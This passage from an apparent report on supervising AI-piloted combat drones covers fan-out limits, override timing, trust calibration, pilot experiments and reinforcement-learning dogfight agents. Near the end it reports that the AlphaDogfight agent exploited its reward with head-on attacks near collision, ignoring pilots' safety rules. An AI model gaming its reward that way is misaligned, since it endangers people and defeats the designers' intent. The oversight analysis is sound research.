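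Crandall and colleagues apply a stricter test to mixed teams: each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to deal with all the others. For example, a team might have one aircraft near the enemy that can be left alone for only 30 seconds and two in the rear that can be left for 300, each needing 20 seconds of attention at a time. Together they need only about half of one supervisor's time, but the team still fails the test because helping both rear aircraft takes 40 seconds, which is longer than the forward one can be left.

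Driverless-car companies face a similar problem in deciding how many remote staff they need to help cars that get stuck. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a support centre where each request creates a large batch of tasks, and calculates how many staff are needed to keep the risk of overload low. It finds that a shared pool of staff is much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. This works because cars across a city mostly need help at different times. Pilots on the same patrol would all be busy at once, so an air force could not count on one to cover for another.

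Waiting can do less harm if the agent has other useful work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents sharing one person who is only sometimes available. An agent with a pending question continues work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. An FQ-44 could similarly keep patrolling and tracking a contact while it waits for a decision, though this helps less when the contact will be out of range in half a minute.

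*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested the formulas against people's performance. Twelve participants, ten of them students, directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying any robots still inside. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, but people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, so the best team size was between four and six.

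None of the four prediction methods they tried gave that answer consistently. The original formula gave higher estimates when the researchers had measured the times on larger teams. People with only two robots had time to keep adjusting routes, which shortened the neglect periods, while people with eight left the routes alone. The version that included waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. If pilots behave like these participants, tests with two CCAs per fighter would underestimate how many a pilot could lead, because a pilot with little to do would keep interfering.

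DARPA's OFFSET programme provides a counterexample to low fan-out figures. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied commanders who each directed a swarm of 100 robots at US Army urban training sites. Adams explains in engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) that the commanders chose a "play" for the swarm to carry out and made small adjustments to it. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commanders' estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, but they completed their missions.

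The fan-out formula doesn't fit this case because the commanders weren't supervising a hundred separate vehicles. An F-22 pilot could similarly give both FQ-44s a single order to hold a line. But the swarm commanders weren't also flying a fighter, and some decisions are hard to combine. If the pilot has to pick out each hostile aircraft, eight contacts still mean eight decisions, however few orders it takes to move the FQ-44s. Approving the contacts as a group saves time but introduces the legal uncertainty over what counts as a specific target group.

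### Whether to override a surprising manoeuvre

Fan-out treats an aircraft as either needing attention or not, but a pilot often can't tell which. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the standard measure for ignoring false alarms. If an FQ-44 suddenly turns away from its patrol line, the agent may have made a mistake, or it may have detected a threat the pilot hasn't seen.

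If 100 of 10,000 manoeuvres (1 per cent) are faulty and 90 per cent of the faulty ones look surprising, the pilot sees 90 surprising mistakes. If 5 per cent of the 9,900 sound manoeuvres also look surprising, the pilot sees another 495 surprises. Only 90 of the 585 surprising manoeuvres, about 15 per cent, are faulty. The pilot's sense of surprise is quite accurate in this example, but most surprising manoeuvres are sound because sound manoeuvres are so much more common.

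Intervening may still be right, depending on how much harm each mistake would do. If the pilot does nothing, the expected harm is 15 per cent of the harm from a missed fault. If the pilot overrides, it is 85 per cent of the harm from a needless override, such as a gap in the patrol or an aircraft sent back towards a missile it was avoiding. Overriding is therefore the better choice only if a missed fault would do more than 495 ÷ 90 = 5.5 times as much harm as a needless override.

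Over open sea, a missed fault might only leave part of the patrol area uncovered for a few minutes. If that is three times as bad as a needless override, the pilot should leave the agent alone. If the FQ-44 is turning towards a crewed fighter, a missed fault could kill someone, which might be hundreds of times as bad as a needless override. The pilot should then override, even though the manoeuvre is probably sound.

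Being near friendly aircraft may also make faults more common, because the agent has more to track. The table shows the effect of this and two other changes. In every row, 90 per cent of faulty manoeuvres look surprising.

| Invented situation | Share of manoeuvres that are faulty | Share of sound manoeuvres that look surprising | Chance that a surprising manoeuvre is faulty | Override pays if a missed fault costs more than |
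|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol over open sea | 1% | 5% | 15% | 5.5 times a needless override |
| Close to friendly aircraft | 5% | 5% | 49% | 1.1 times |
| New agent that the pilot doesn't know | 1% | 20% | 4% | 22 times |
| Much more reliable agent | 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 55.5 times |

A needless override can also be dangerous close to friendly aircraft. The agent may be turning to avoid a third aircraft that isn't on the pilot's display, and cancelling the turn could cause the collision the pilot fears. If a needless override is a third as harmful as a missed fault, the ratio is only 3. That is still enough to justify overriding if 5 per cent of manoeuvres there are faulty, but not if only 1 per cent are. The pilot would have to know the agent's error rate in that particular situation, and a general impression that it usually works isn't enough.

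Buying time is sometimes better than either overriding the agent or doing nothing. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) analyses strategies that pass a decision between person and machine and can include steps to delay it. For example, the pilot might order an FQ-44 to climb away from the friendly fighter and then work out what the drone was doing. The agent faces the same choice when deciding whether to ask for help. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as weighing the delay and the demand on a person's attention against the risk of an irreversible error.

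Harmless surprises use up attention even if the pilot rightly ignores them. If two FQ-44s each make a visible manoeuvre every 30 seconds, the pilot will see about 14 surprising manoeuvres an hour, of which 12 are sound. Spending 20 seconds on each would take about a quarter of the pilot's spare attention.

### How long a takeover takes

The override calculation also assumes that the command arrives in time. The pilot has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send the command, and then the aircraft has to respond. If noticing takes 10 seconds, understanding 10, deciding 5, and sending the command and getting a response 5, the total is 30 seconds. Noticing counts as waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's formula, and the remaining 20 seconds are the interaction time from the fan-out example.

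An FQ-44 that drifts towards a border 30 kilometres away at 250 metres per second will reach it in two minutes, so the pilot has enough time to override. One that turns towards an F-22 two kilometres away, closing at 100 metres per second, will hit it in 20 seconds. Weighing the harm of a missed fault against that of a needless override, the pilot should certainly override, but it would be too late. Only automatic collision avoidance, or a rule that keeps the aircraft further apart, can deal with that fault. In less extreme cases the pilot will sometimes be quick enough. If half of all overrides come too late to help, a missed fault has to do 11 times as much harm as a needless override, instead of 5.5 times, before overriding is worthwhile.

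Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into similar steps: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that plan as a command. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robot is. This step takes longer when the robots differ, because the person must also remember what each one can do. A pilot whose two FQ-44s run agents from different companies might have this difficulty even though the aircraft look identical.

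Alerts can help people notice things faster, but Olsen and Goodrich warn of two drawbacks. The software may draw attention to the wrong thing, as when a security system keeps showing the guard trees moving in the wind. And a person who didn't choose what to look at may need longer to work out why it matters.

Better displays help operators understand a situation more than they help them decide what to do. *Relic* (2026), which studied people overseeing an organisation of software agents, found that even with clearer information, people reasoned more slowly than the agents, which kept working while the person read and thought. Pausing the agents gave the person time, but with frequent pauses the system would keep waiting for its operator. A jet can't pause in mid-air, and the nearest equivalent, circling in a safe area, takes it off patrol.

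A time-limited veto, like the 30-second one in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, has to fit the same budget. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a well-known ten-level scale of automation, on which this arrangement is level 6. The scale does not distinguish a 30-second veto from a 3-second one, although a pilot who needs 25 seconds to notice, understand and decide would have no control with the shorter one.

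### Losing practice

A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes and can be left alone for longer, but it also creates new problems for the person supervising it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people with whatever remains, often without much thought about whether those tasks go together or what support they need. The operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Diagnosing a failure requires understanding, and stabilising the process by hand requires manual skill, but an operator who only watches gets little practice at either. Bainbridge wrote that "taking away the easy parts" can make the difficult parts harder (quoted in Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

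Monitoring requires skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises her point that people without the skill to do the task wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and similar systems, and her argument only partly fits a CCA. F-22 pilots could lose the judgement needed to see that an interception is going wrong and to think of a better plan. They won't forget how to fly, since they still fly their own aircraft, and a takeover doesn't involve steering the FQ-44 by hand. They could practise making such judgements in simulators if the simulated failures resemble real ones. But simulators can't include failures that nobody has thought of, and those are the most likely to need a person.

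The last row of the table shows that when the agent's fault rate drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the share of surprises that are real faults drops from about 15 per cent to 2 per cent. Pilots who have seen fifty unexpected turns end well will react more slowly to the next one. This is reasonable, since most surprises are harmless, but it also delays their response to a real fault.

### Calibrated trust

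How long a pilot leaves an FQ-44 alone depends partly on trust. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner. If a distrustful pilot checks an FQ-44 every 40 seconds when it could have managed for 100, fan-out falls from 6 to 3. A pilot who trusts the aircraft too much seems able to supervise more of them, but only because some are going wrong unnoticed.

John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper *Trust in Automation* gives the standard account of how much people should trust a machine. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that, along with workload and other factors, influences whether people rely on the machine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as letting an agent that has misread the situation carry on, and too little leads people to reject useful help.

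Trust also has to fit the situation. Suppose an agent handles 99.9 per cent of manoeuvres correctly over open sea and 95 per cent near friendly aircraft, and spends about four-fifths of its time over open sea. Its overall record is roughly 99 per cent. A pilot who expects 99 per cent everywhere is right on average, but too suspicious over open sea and far too relaxed near friendly aircraft, where the agent fails five times as often as expected. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that distinguishes between situations.

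People can base their trust in a machine on its past performance, an understanding of how it works, or the purpose for which its designers built it. A pilot who relies only on past performance has little basis for trust after a software update. Knowing how the agent chooses between holding its position and evading would be a better guide, if that part of the software hasn't changed.

Calibration can slip without anyone noticing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI tools reported that they checked the output less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. Some realised only later that they had stopped checking properly. One participant recalled that a citation of a nonexistent article jolted them back to attention. They were doing ordinary computer work, and a pilot in danger may well stay more alert. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists several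 ways oversight can weaken when agents produce more than people can review, including fatigue from repeated approval requests, and notes that this can go on long before anything visibly fails. A patrol that ends well is therefore weak evidence that the pilot was supervising it.

### What has to be measured

Models like these can show which quantities matter and rule out some arrangements, such as a veto window shorter than the time a person needs to use it, but they can't supply the values. To replace the invented values, testers would have to measure neglect time while the patrol is under attack, and takeover times including the slowest, since a pilot who needs 20 seconds on average will sometimes need 40. They would also have to count how often sound manoeuvres surprise pilots. The number of commands a pilot gives is not an adequate measure of supervision, because the participants in *Looks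 Fine to Me* could stay busy with an AI tool without thinking about what it produced.

Experiments can provide some of this, but mostly in artificial conditions. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. The review found that most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited application to the real world.

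The agent's fault rate is especially hard to measure because faults are rare. If testers watch 300 manoeuvres and see no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 manoeuvres without a fault, in conditions like those the pilot will face. A new version of the agent may have different faults, so they would have to start again after each update.

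## Controlled experiments on workload, trust and taking back control

Simulator experiments can measure some of these quantities with real pilots, usually in sessions of about two hours. The experiment closest to the F-22 pilot's job comes from CAE, which makes flight simulators. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people in an F-16 simulator and gave each four CCAs to direct from a tablet in the cockpit. Half were military pilots who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and the others had hardly flown.

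### Trust in four aircraft at once

Each participant flew four missions against air defences. Each mission had five radar signals, some from real targets and some from decoys. Each signal had a confidence score based on the CCAs' combined sensor readings, and under the rules participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made about half of the scores misleading. Participants could check a score by opening the readings from individual CCAs, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet throughout the mission.

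Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where most scores were accurate and 2.37 in the two where most were wrong. People also followed more recommendations and identified more signals correctly when most scores were accurate. So their trust tracked the system's accuracy, but a prompt, truthful report after every decision helped them. An F-22 pilot may not learn for hours whether a contact the agent dismissed was a decoy.

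Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions set the level of trust and that later changes in accuracy did not shift it much. If so, a pilot on a long patrol whose FQ-44s did well at first would be slow to notice a decline. However, the mission that started badly had three wrong scores out of five, while the one that started well had two, so someone who ignored the order and averaged the scores would have given similar ratings. A fairer test would keep the number of wrong scores the same and change only when they came. The paper's design table and results section also give different schedules for two of the missions, and the trust ratings make sense only with the schedule in the results section.

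Trust ratings during the missions did not correlate significantly with performance. A questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48), but by then participants knew how well they had done, so success may have produced the trust. Scielzo and Lin also tried to raise workload by having some fishing boats turn hostile. This had little consistent effect, and they suspect that the boats were not demanding enough.

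A second experiment tested whether errors by one aircraft reduce a pilot's trust in the others. Researchers call this the pull-down effect and had studied it mainly in laboratories. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues studied it with thirteen experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six simulated missions with four CCAs, reported any odd behaviour and picked one CCA to strike a ground target. In four of the missions, one CCA made errors.

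The faulty aircraft added to the pilots' workload, but the pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly. Giving the CCAs different names and supposed capabilities did not change this. Lyons warned that the sample was small and that the result needs replication. Thirteen pilots may be too few to reveal a modest drop in trust.

If the finding holds, a pilot could stop relying on one FQ-44 and still rely on the other. That is sensible when one aircraft has a broken sensor. But if both aircraft run the same agent and the fault is in the software, an error by one is good evidence that the other will make it too, so the pilot should trust both less.

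### Approving targets while flying

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower task. Forty military aircrew, aged about 24 on average, flew a low route over hilly terrain in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds a drone proposed a target. The cockpit display showed the target, a reference object and a sentence describing where one lay relative to the other. Half of these sentences were wrong, and participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether each one was correct.

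After the first flight, 18 of the participants spent about 45 minutes at a desk practising 160 of these judgements with feedback. The other 22 did not practise. Everyone flew again the next day.

| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

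On their first flight, these aircrew added almost nothing by checking the drones' proposals. They spent more than seven seconds on each one, but their error rate was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Short training helped a great deal, although the comparison group did nothing in the meantime, so the experiment can't show that this kind of practice is better than another. Both groups reported a similar fall in workload on the second flight, so asking pilots how well they were coping would not have revealed which group was still getting 43 per cent of its answers wrong.

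Comparing a sentence with a picture is much simpler than deciding whether an aircraft is hostile, and older pilots might do better. But the result calls into question the value of human approval, because a person who makes many errors can make a good agent's decisions worse. Suppose the agent is right about 95 targets in every 100, and the pilot misjudges a quarter of the targets the agent gets right and a quarter of those it gets wrong. The pilot would stop about four of the five mistaken attacks but also refuse about 24 of the 95 correct ones. Requiring approval would be worthwhile only if a mistaken attack did more than about six times as much harm as a missed opportunity. Shooting down an airliner would easily do that much harm, but wasting a missile on a decoy probably wouldn't.

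These numbers are only an illustration, but research on other kinds of work suggests the same. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments) in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform whichever of the two did better alone. The gains were clearer in creating content than in making decisions.

### Single manoeuvres or broader orders

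In an earlier US Air Force experiment, nine former military pilots each flew a simulated fighter while directing three drones against four enemy aircraft. The pilots had ten minutes to win before a bomber arrived and became vulnerable. They could order a single manoeuvre, such as a left turn, or give a broader order to fly in formation or attack a target.

In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) used video of those sessions to build a computer model of the pilot's workload. The model adds up scores for seeing, hearing, thinking and moving, and treats a total above 60 as overload. The total averaged about 42 with the drones and 34 without them. In the sample run plotted in the paper, it passed 60 twice, both times when a radio call came in. That matters for a CCA supervisor, who may get a call from another pilot just as the agent sends an alert.

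In the model, issuing a broad order scores 6.6 points for workload, only slightly less than ordering a single manoeuvre, which scores 7.3. Deciding whether to override a drone scores 11.2, and planning for all three drones scores 11.8. The modellers took these values from a standard scale, so they are assumptions rather than measurements. They suggest that a broad order may help mainly because the pilot gives fewer orders and makes fewer plans. Much of that saving would disappear if the pilot then spent the time deciding whether to override the drones.

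Schwerd and Schulte, at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, let pilots choose how much to delegate. The pilots used a high level of automation when time was short and took low-level control to improve plans the software had generated. Earlier trials at the same institute had used high automation throughout, which sometimes left pilots with too little to do. This is a good argument for letting the supervisor change the style of command during a flight. Doing so gives the pilot one more decision to make, and testers can't assume that a single measured interaction time applies to the whole patrol.

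The display may matter as much as the style of command. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes flight tests in which a battle manager aboard one jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two agent-controlled jets. CAE's participants all gave their orders on a tablet, so the experiment cannot separate the workload of managing the CCAs from that of looking down at a screen.

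### Trust measured in a real jet

In 2021, researchers began to measure pilots' trust in agents during flight for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which was developing agents for dogfights. The University of Iowa announced the work in its Operator Performance Laboratory's *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting*. The university fitted an L-29, an old two-seat training jet, with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical reactions. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the agent instructed, while the pilot being studied sat behind and worked on a battle-management task as though the agent were flying. The enemy aircraft were simulated.

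According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the software company SoarTech led the first phase of this research and modelled trust from the pilots' physical data and their use of the system. In slides about the project, Taylor lists the signals as heart rate, the skin's electrical response, eye movements, attention to other tasks and whether the pilot took over. A pilot who keeps looking up from the display during a routine turn presumably has doubts about the agent. The researchers planned to compare this estimate of trust with the agent's record in similar situations, and then help the pilot adjust their trust to match that record. An instrument could then check during a flight whether the pilot's trust was calibrated, and in particular whether it fitted the situation.

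These signals also have other causes. Hard turns raise the heart rate whatever the pilot thinks of the agent, and looking outside is a good habit in any pilot. Even in a stationary simulator, the effect on the heart can be tiny. In CAE's experiment, pilots' heart rates changed around the time they learned whether they had been right, but the average difference was about one-fourteenth of the ordinary spread in the readings. It was statistically significant but far too small to show whether a particular pilot trusted a particular CCA. A takeover is much clearer evidence of distrust, but it comes too late to prevent the problem.

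Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested more directly what pilots know. During a flight, they asked pilots where one of their drones was and timed how long the pilots' eyes took to find it, varying the number of drones under control. A delay of several seconds very likely means the pilot had lost track of the drone.

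Later work in Iowa tried to improve the pilot's attention as well as measure it. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports an experiment in which pilots went through real air combat manoeuvres while simulated agents appeared to control the aircraft. The pilots also did combat tasks that did not involve flying. With a system that guided how they divided their attention, they performed better, trusted the agents more and had a lower mental workload. The better performance is encouraging, but greater trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before.

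These pilots all sat in the aircraft that the agent was supposed to be flying, so they could feel a turn begin, and a bad manoeuvre could have hurt them. The supervisor of an FQ-44 sees only a symbol move on a display, and if something goes wrong, the loss is usually only the aircraft. That supervisor will probably notice a fault later and fear it less, so the L-29 results may overestimate how closely CCA pilots will watch the agent.

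Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, tracked how crews gained and lost trust over about 200 hours of autonomous flight. Unlike participants in simulator studies, these crews faced real risk over a long period. But the study had no comparison group, so other changes during the tests could also explain why trust rose or fell.

### When automation fails

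Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, the best-known summary of how people cope when automation fails. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher if the machine takes on later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

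More automation improved performance while the system worked, and tended to reduce workload. It also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the system failed. This harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. On the patrol, an agent that only marks a contact as probably hostile is therefore less likely to cause it than one that also recommends which FQ-44 should attack, even if the pilot still has to approve.

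Another older experiment tested a division of work similar to the one the US Air Force now describes. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to fire. Participants tracked targets least accurately under manual control, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Leaving the decision to fire with the pilot therefore had a practical benefit, apart from any legal or moral reason, because having a task kept the pilot more alert.

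Some researchers doubt that such findings carry over to complicated jobs. The engineer David Kaber objected that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the theory in some places and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally, arguing that complex systems behave differently in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't predict performance in a control room by adding up results from simple tasks. In 2020 they reported experiments with licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulators that did not show the trade-off.

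The nuclear result is important because the operators were professionals doing work close to their real job. They also worked in crews, with procedures to follow and usually some time to think. An F-22 pilot has none of that help in the last minute before an interception, and so is more like a lone laboratory participant than a control-room crew is. It is reasonable to expect the trade-off in the cockpit until an experiment with pilots shows otherwise, but the size of the effect is unknown.

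Findings about workload conflict even for a task as familiar as driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated cars found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Low workload can mean either that the agent is working as intended or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention and will be slow to take over.

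### Whether explanations help

Agent transparency means displaying an agent's goal, reasoning and expected outcome along with its recommendation. This is meant to help supervisors accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, but it could also give them more to read than they have time for.

In 2016, Mercado and colleagues tested whether seeing more of an agent's reasoning helped people who were playing the operator of several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Its preferred plan was wrong three times in eight because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. People made better choices as the agent showed more of its reasoning, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. The researchers noted that earlier studies had found the same benefit, but with higher workload and slower responses.

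Wright and colleagues got a more mixed result in the same year. Their participants led a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes, about a third of them wrong. Seeing the agent's reasoning made people less likely to accept a bad suggestion. When the agent added more detail, performance fell and people accepted bad suggestions more often.

These results are consistent with one another if an explanation helps only when it gives the person something to check. An operator who knows the commander's intention can see that a plan has ignored it. Detail that the operator cannot judge takes time and may make the advice look better founded than it is. The message "turning away from a missile launch to the north" is useful to the F-22 pilot because another sensor may confirm or contradict it, whereas a list of the agent's twelve highest-ranked options is not useful,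 at least until the debrief.

Taylor's slides cite a 2006 experiment in which pilots calibrated their trust better with an aid that updated its confidence than with one that gave only its overall reliability. But in CAE's experiment, misleading confidence scores led people to attack decoys and ignore real targets. Updating the score helps only if it falls when the agent becomes less reliable, and an agent may still report 90 per cent confidence in a situation its designers never considered.

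### Failures far more common than in service

These experiments all share a problem, which is that the machines fail very often.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scielzo and Lin | 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience | About half of the confidence scores |
| Lyons and colleagues | 13 experienced fighter pilots | 4 of the 24 CCAs that each pilot observed |
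| Hurault and colleagues | 40 young military aircrew | Half of the proposals |
| Mercado and colleagues | People playing a drone operator | 3 of every 8 preferred plans |
| Wright and colleagues | People playing a convoy leader | About a third of the suggestions |

No air force would field an agent that was wrong half the time. Experimenters use high error rates because they would otherwise have few errors to study. CAE's 28 participants saw at most 560 confidence scores in total, and at an error rate of 1 per cent only five or six of those would have been wrong.

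But people behave differently when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched pictures of luggage for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Pilots have better training and more at stake, but an experiment with frequent failures probably still makes supervisors look more vigilant than they will be after many quiet patrols. It may also exaggerate their workload, since pilots who expect trouble check more often.

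One solution is to run a long, uneventful session and stage a single failure near the end. Each pilot then provides only one useful observation, because anyone who has just seen the agent fail will be on guard. If 10 out of 40 pilots missed the failure, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 13 to 41 per cent. An air force would need many pilots, for several hours each, to find out whether a new display had lowered that rate.

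## Agents trained in simulation and tested in crewed jets

Engineers can collect data on an agent much more easily than on its supervisor, because they can put the agent through millions of simulated fights. Since December 2022 they have also flown agents in real fighters, with pilots on board to watch.

### How an agent learns to fight

Engineers train these agents by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. At each step the simulator gives the agent a description of the situation, called the state. The agent picks an action, and the simulator works out the next state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, starts out close to random. The training software keeps adjusting the policy to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely.

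*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin built for simulated dogfights, or close-range fights between aircraft. The agent's inputs included the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. It set the throttle, the rudder and the controls for pitch and roll 50 times per simulated second. A fight lasted up to 300 seconds, and an aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet.

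The simulator's own reward depended only on damage to the opponent. The agent scored by pointing its nose almost exactly at the other aircraft from between 500 and 3,000 feet away:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

That gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and nothing at 3,000. An agent early in training rarely gets into that position, so it earns almost no reward to learn from. One remedy is reward shaping, in which engineers add points for steps towards the goal. Lockheed's team gave points for getting behind the opponent and deducted them for flying too low. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that shaping can encourage unintended behaviour. They preferred to start an agent on easy versions of the task and make them harder as it improved.

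Lockheed's agent consisted of three specialised policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. In one version, the fourth policy's reward depended only on hits given and taken, and the agent won 150 of 300 test fights. The version the team entered in the competition won 191. Its fourth policy was also penalised for pointing away from the opponent or flying low. The two versions differed in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

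An agent trained against a single opponent may learn only that opponent's weaknesses. DeMay and colleagues used self-play, in which the newest version of an agent fights stored copies of earlier ones and joins the store once it wins often enough. Lockheed added thirty other opponents. Training one of its specialised policies took up to a month on a machine that ran 21 simulations at once.

### When only winning counts

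Two of Lockheed's specialised policies earned the same reward whichever side they attacked from, and they learned to attack from every side, including head on. A reward for winning can favour head-on attacks. In an invented example, a head-on attack wins 60 per cent of fights, loses 30 per cent and ends in a collision in the other 10 per cent, while a patient approach from behind wins 50 per cent, loses 35 per cent and draws the rest. If a win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a defeat or collision −1, the head-on attack averages 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points and the patient approach averages 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15.

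Training would therefore favour the head-on attack, although one fight in ten ends in a collision, a risk no pilot would accept. If an engineer raised the collision penalty from 1 point to 5, with the same aircraft and opponent, the head-on attack would average −0.2 points and the patient approach would score higher.

The right penalty for a collision is less obvious for a CCA. An FQ-44 carries nobody, so a commander might accept some risk of it hitting an enemy fighter, but almost none of it hitting the F-22 it accompanies. The reward needs different penalties for the two collisions, and an engineer may have set them months before the patrol. The F-22 pilot can't change them in flight unless the designers provide a choice of policies.

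### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether agents could learn to dogfight. Eight teams took part, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator. Preliminary rounds began in November 2019, and the final took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. The winning agent, from Heron Systems of Maryland, then beat a human F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0, Johns Hopkins APL announced. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

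Luck is an unlikely explanation for the five straight wins, even though five fights are a small sample. An agent that wins only 55 per cent of its fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty. But Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent, which came second, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

The conditions are a better reason for caution. Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) noted never happens in real combat. The organisers tried to give the human pilot, Banger, equivalent information through a virtual-reality headset, but Banger had to read a display, whereas the agent received exact numbers. Banger also couldn't feel the aircraft turn.

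The agent also flew dangerously close to its opponent. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it turned straight towards the other aircraft, fired its gun and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally forbid pilots to make such head-on attacks or come within 500 feet of each other. The simulator's formula awarded the most damage at 500 feet, and the rules that Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for a near miss. The Washington Times (2024) reported that nobody had yet trained the agent to follow pilots' safety rules.

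Banger gave a similar explanation after losing. The agent had stayed within the F-16's physical limits but lacked the habits that training instils in pilots. The 5–0 score therefore partly measured the advantage of ignoring rules meant to keep people alive in practice fights. A real enemy may ignore those rules too, so the result doesn't prove that head-on gun attacks are bad tactics.

DARPA's programme manager was also sceptical. He said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" (quoted in The Next Web, 2020) and suggested that the agent might have exploited some quirk of the software. Flying agents in a real aircraft would test this.

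### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose controls the Air Force can program to imitate those of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights with agents to early December 2022. An engineer explains in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that an agent sends its commands to the X-62A as if it were still flying a simulated aircraft. Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, was one of the companies that supplied agents.

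The team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, then flew nose to nose with the F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the two aircraft were just over a second apart.

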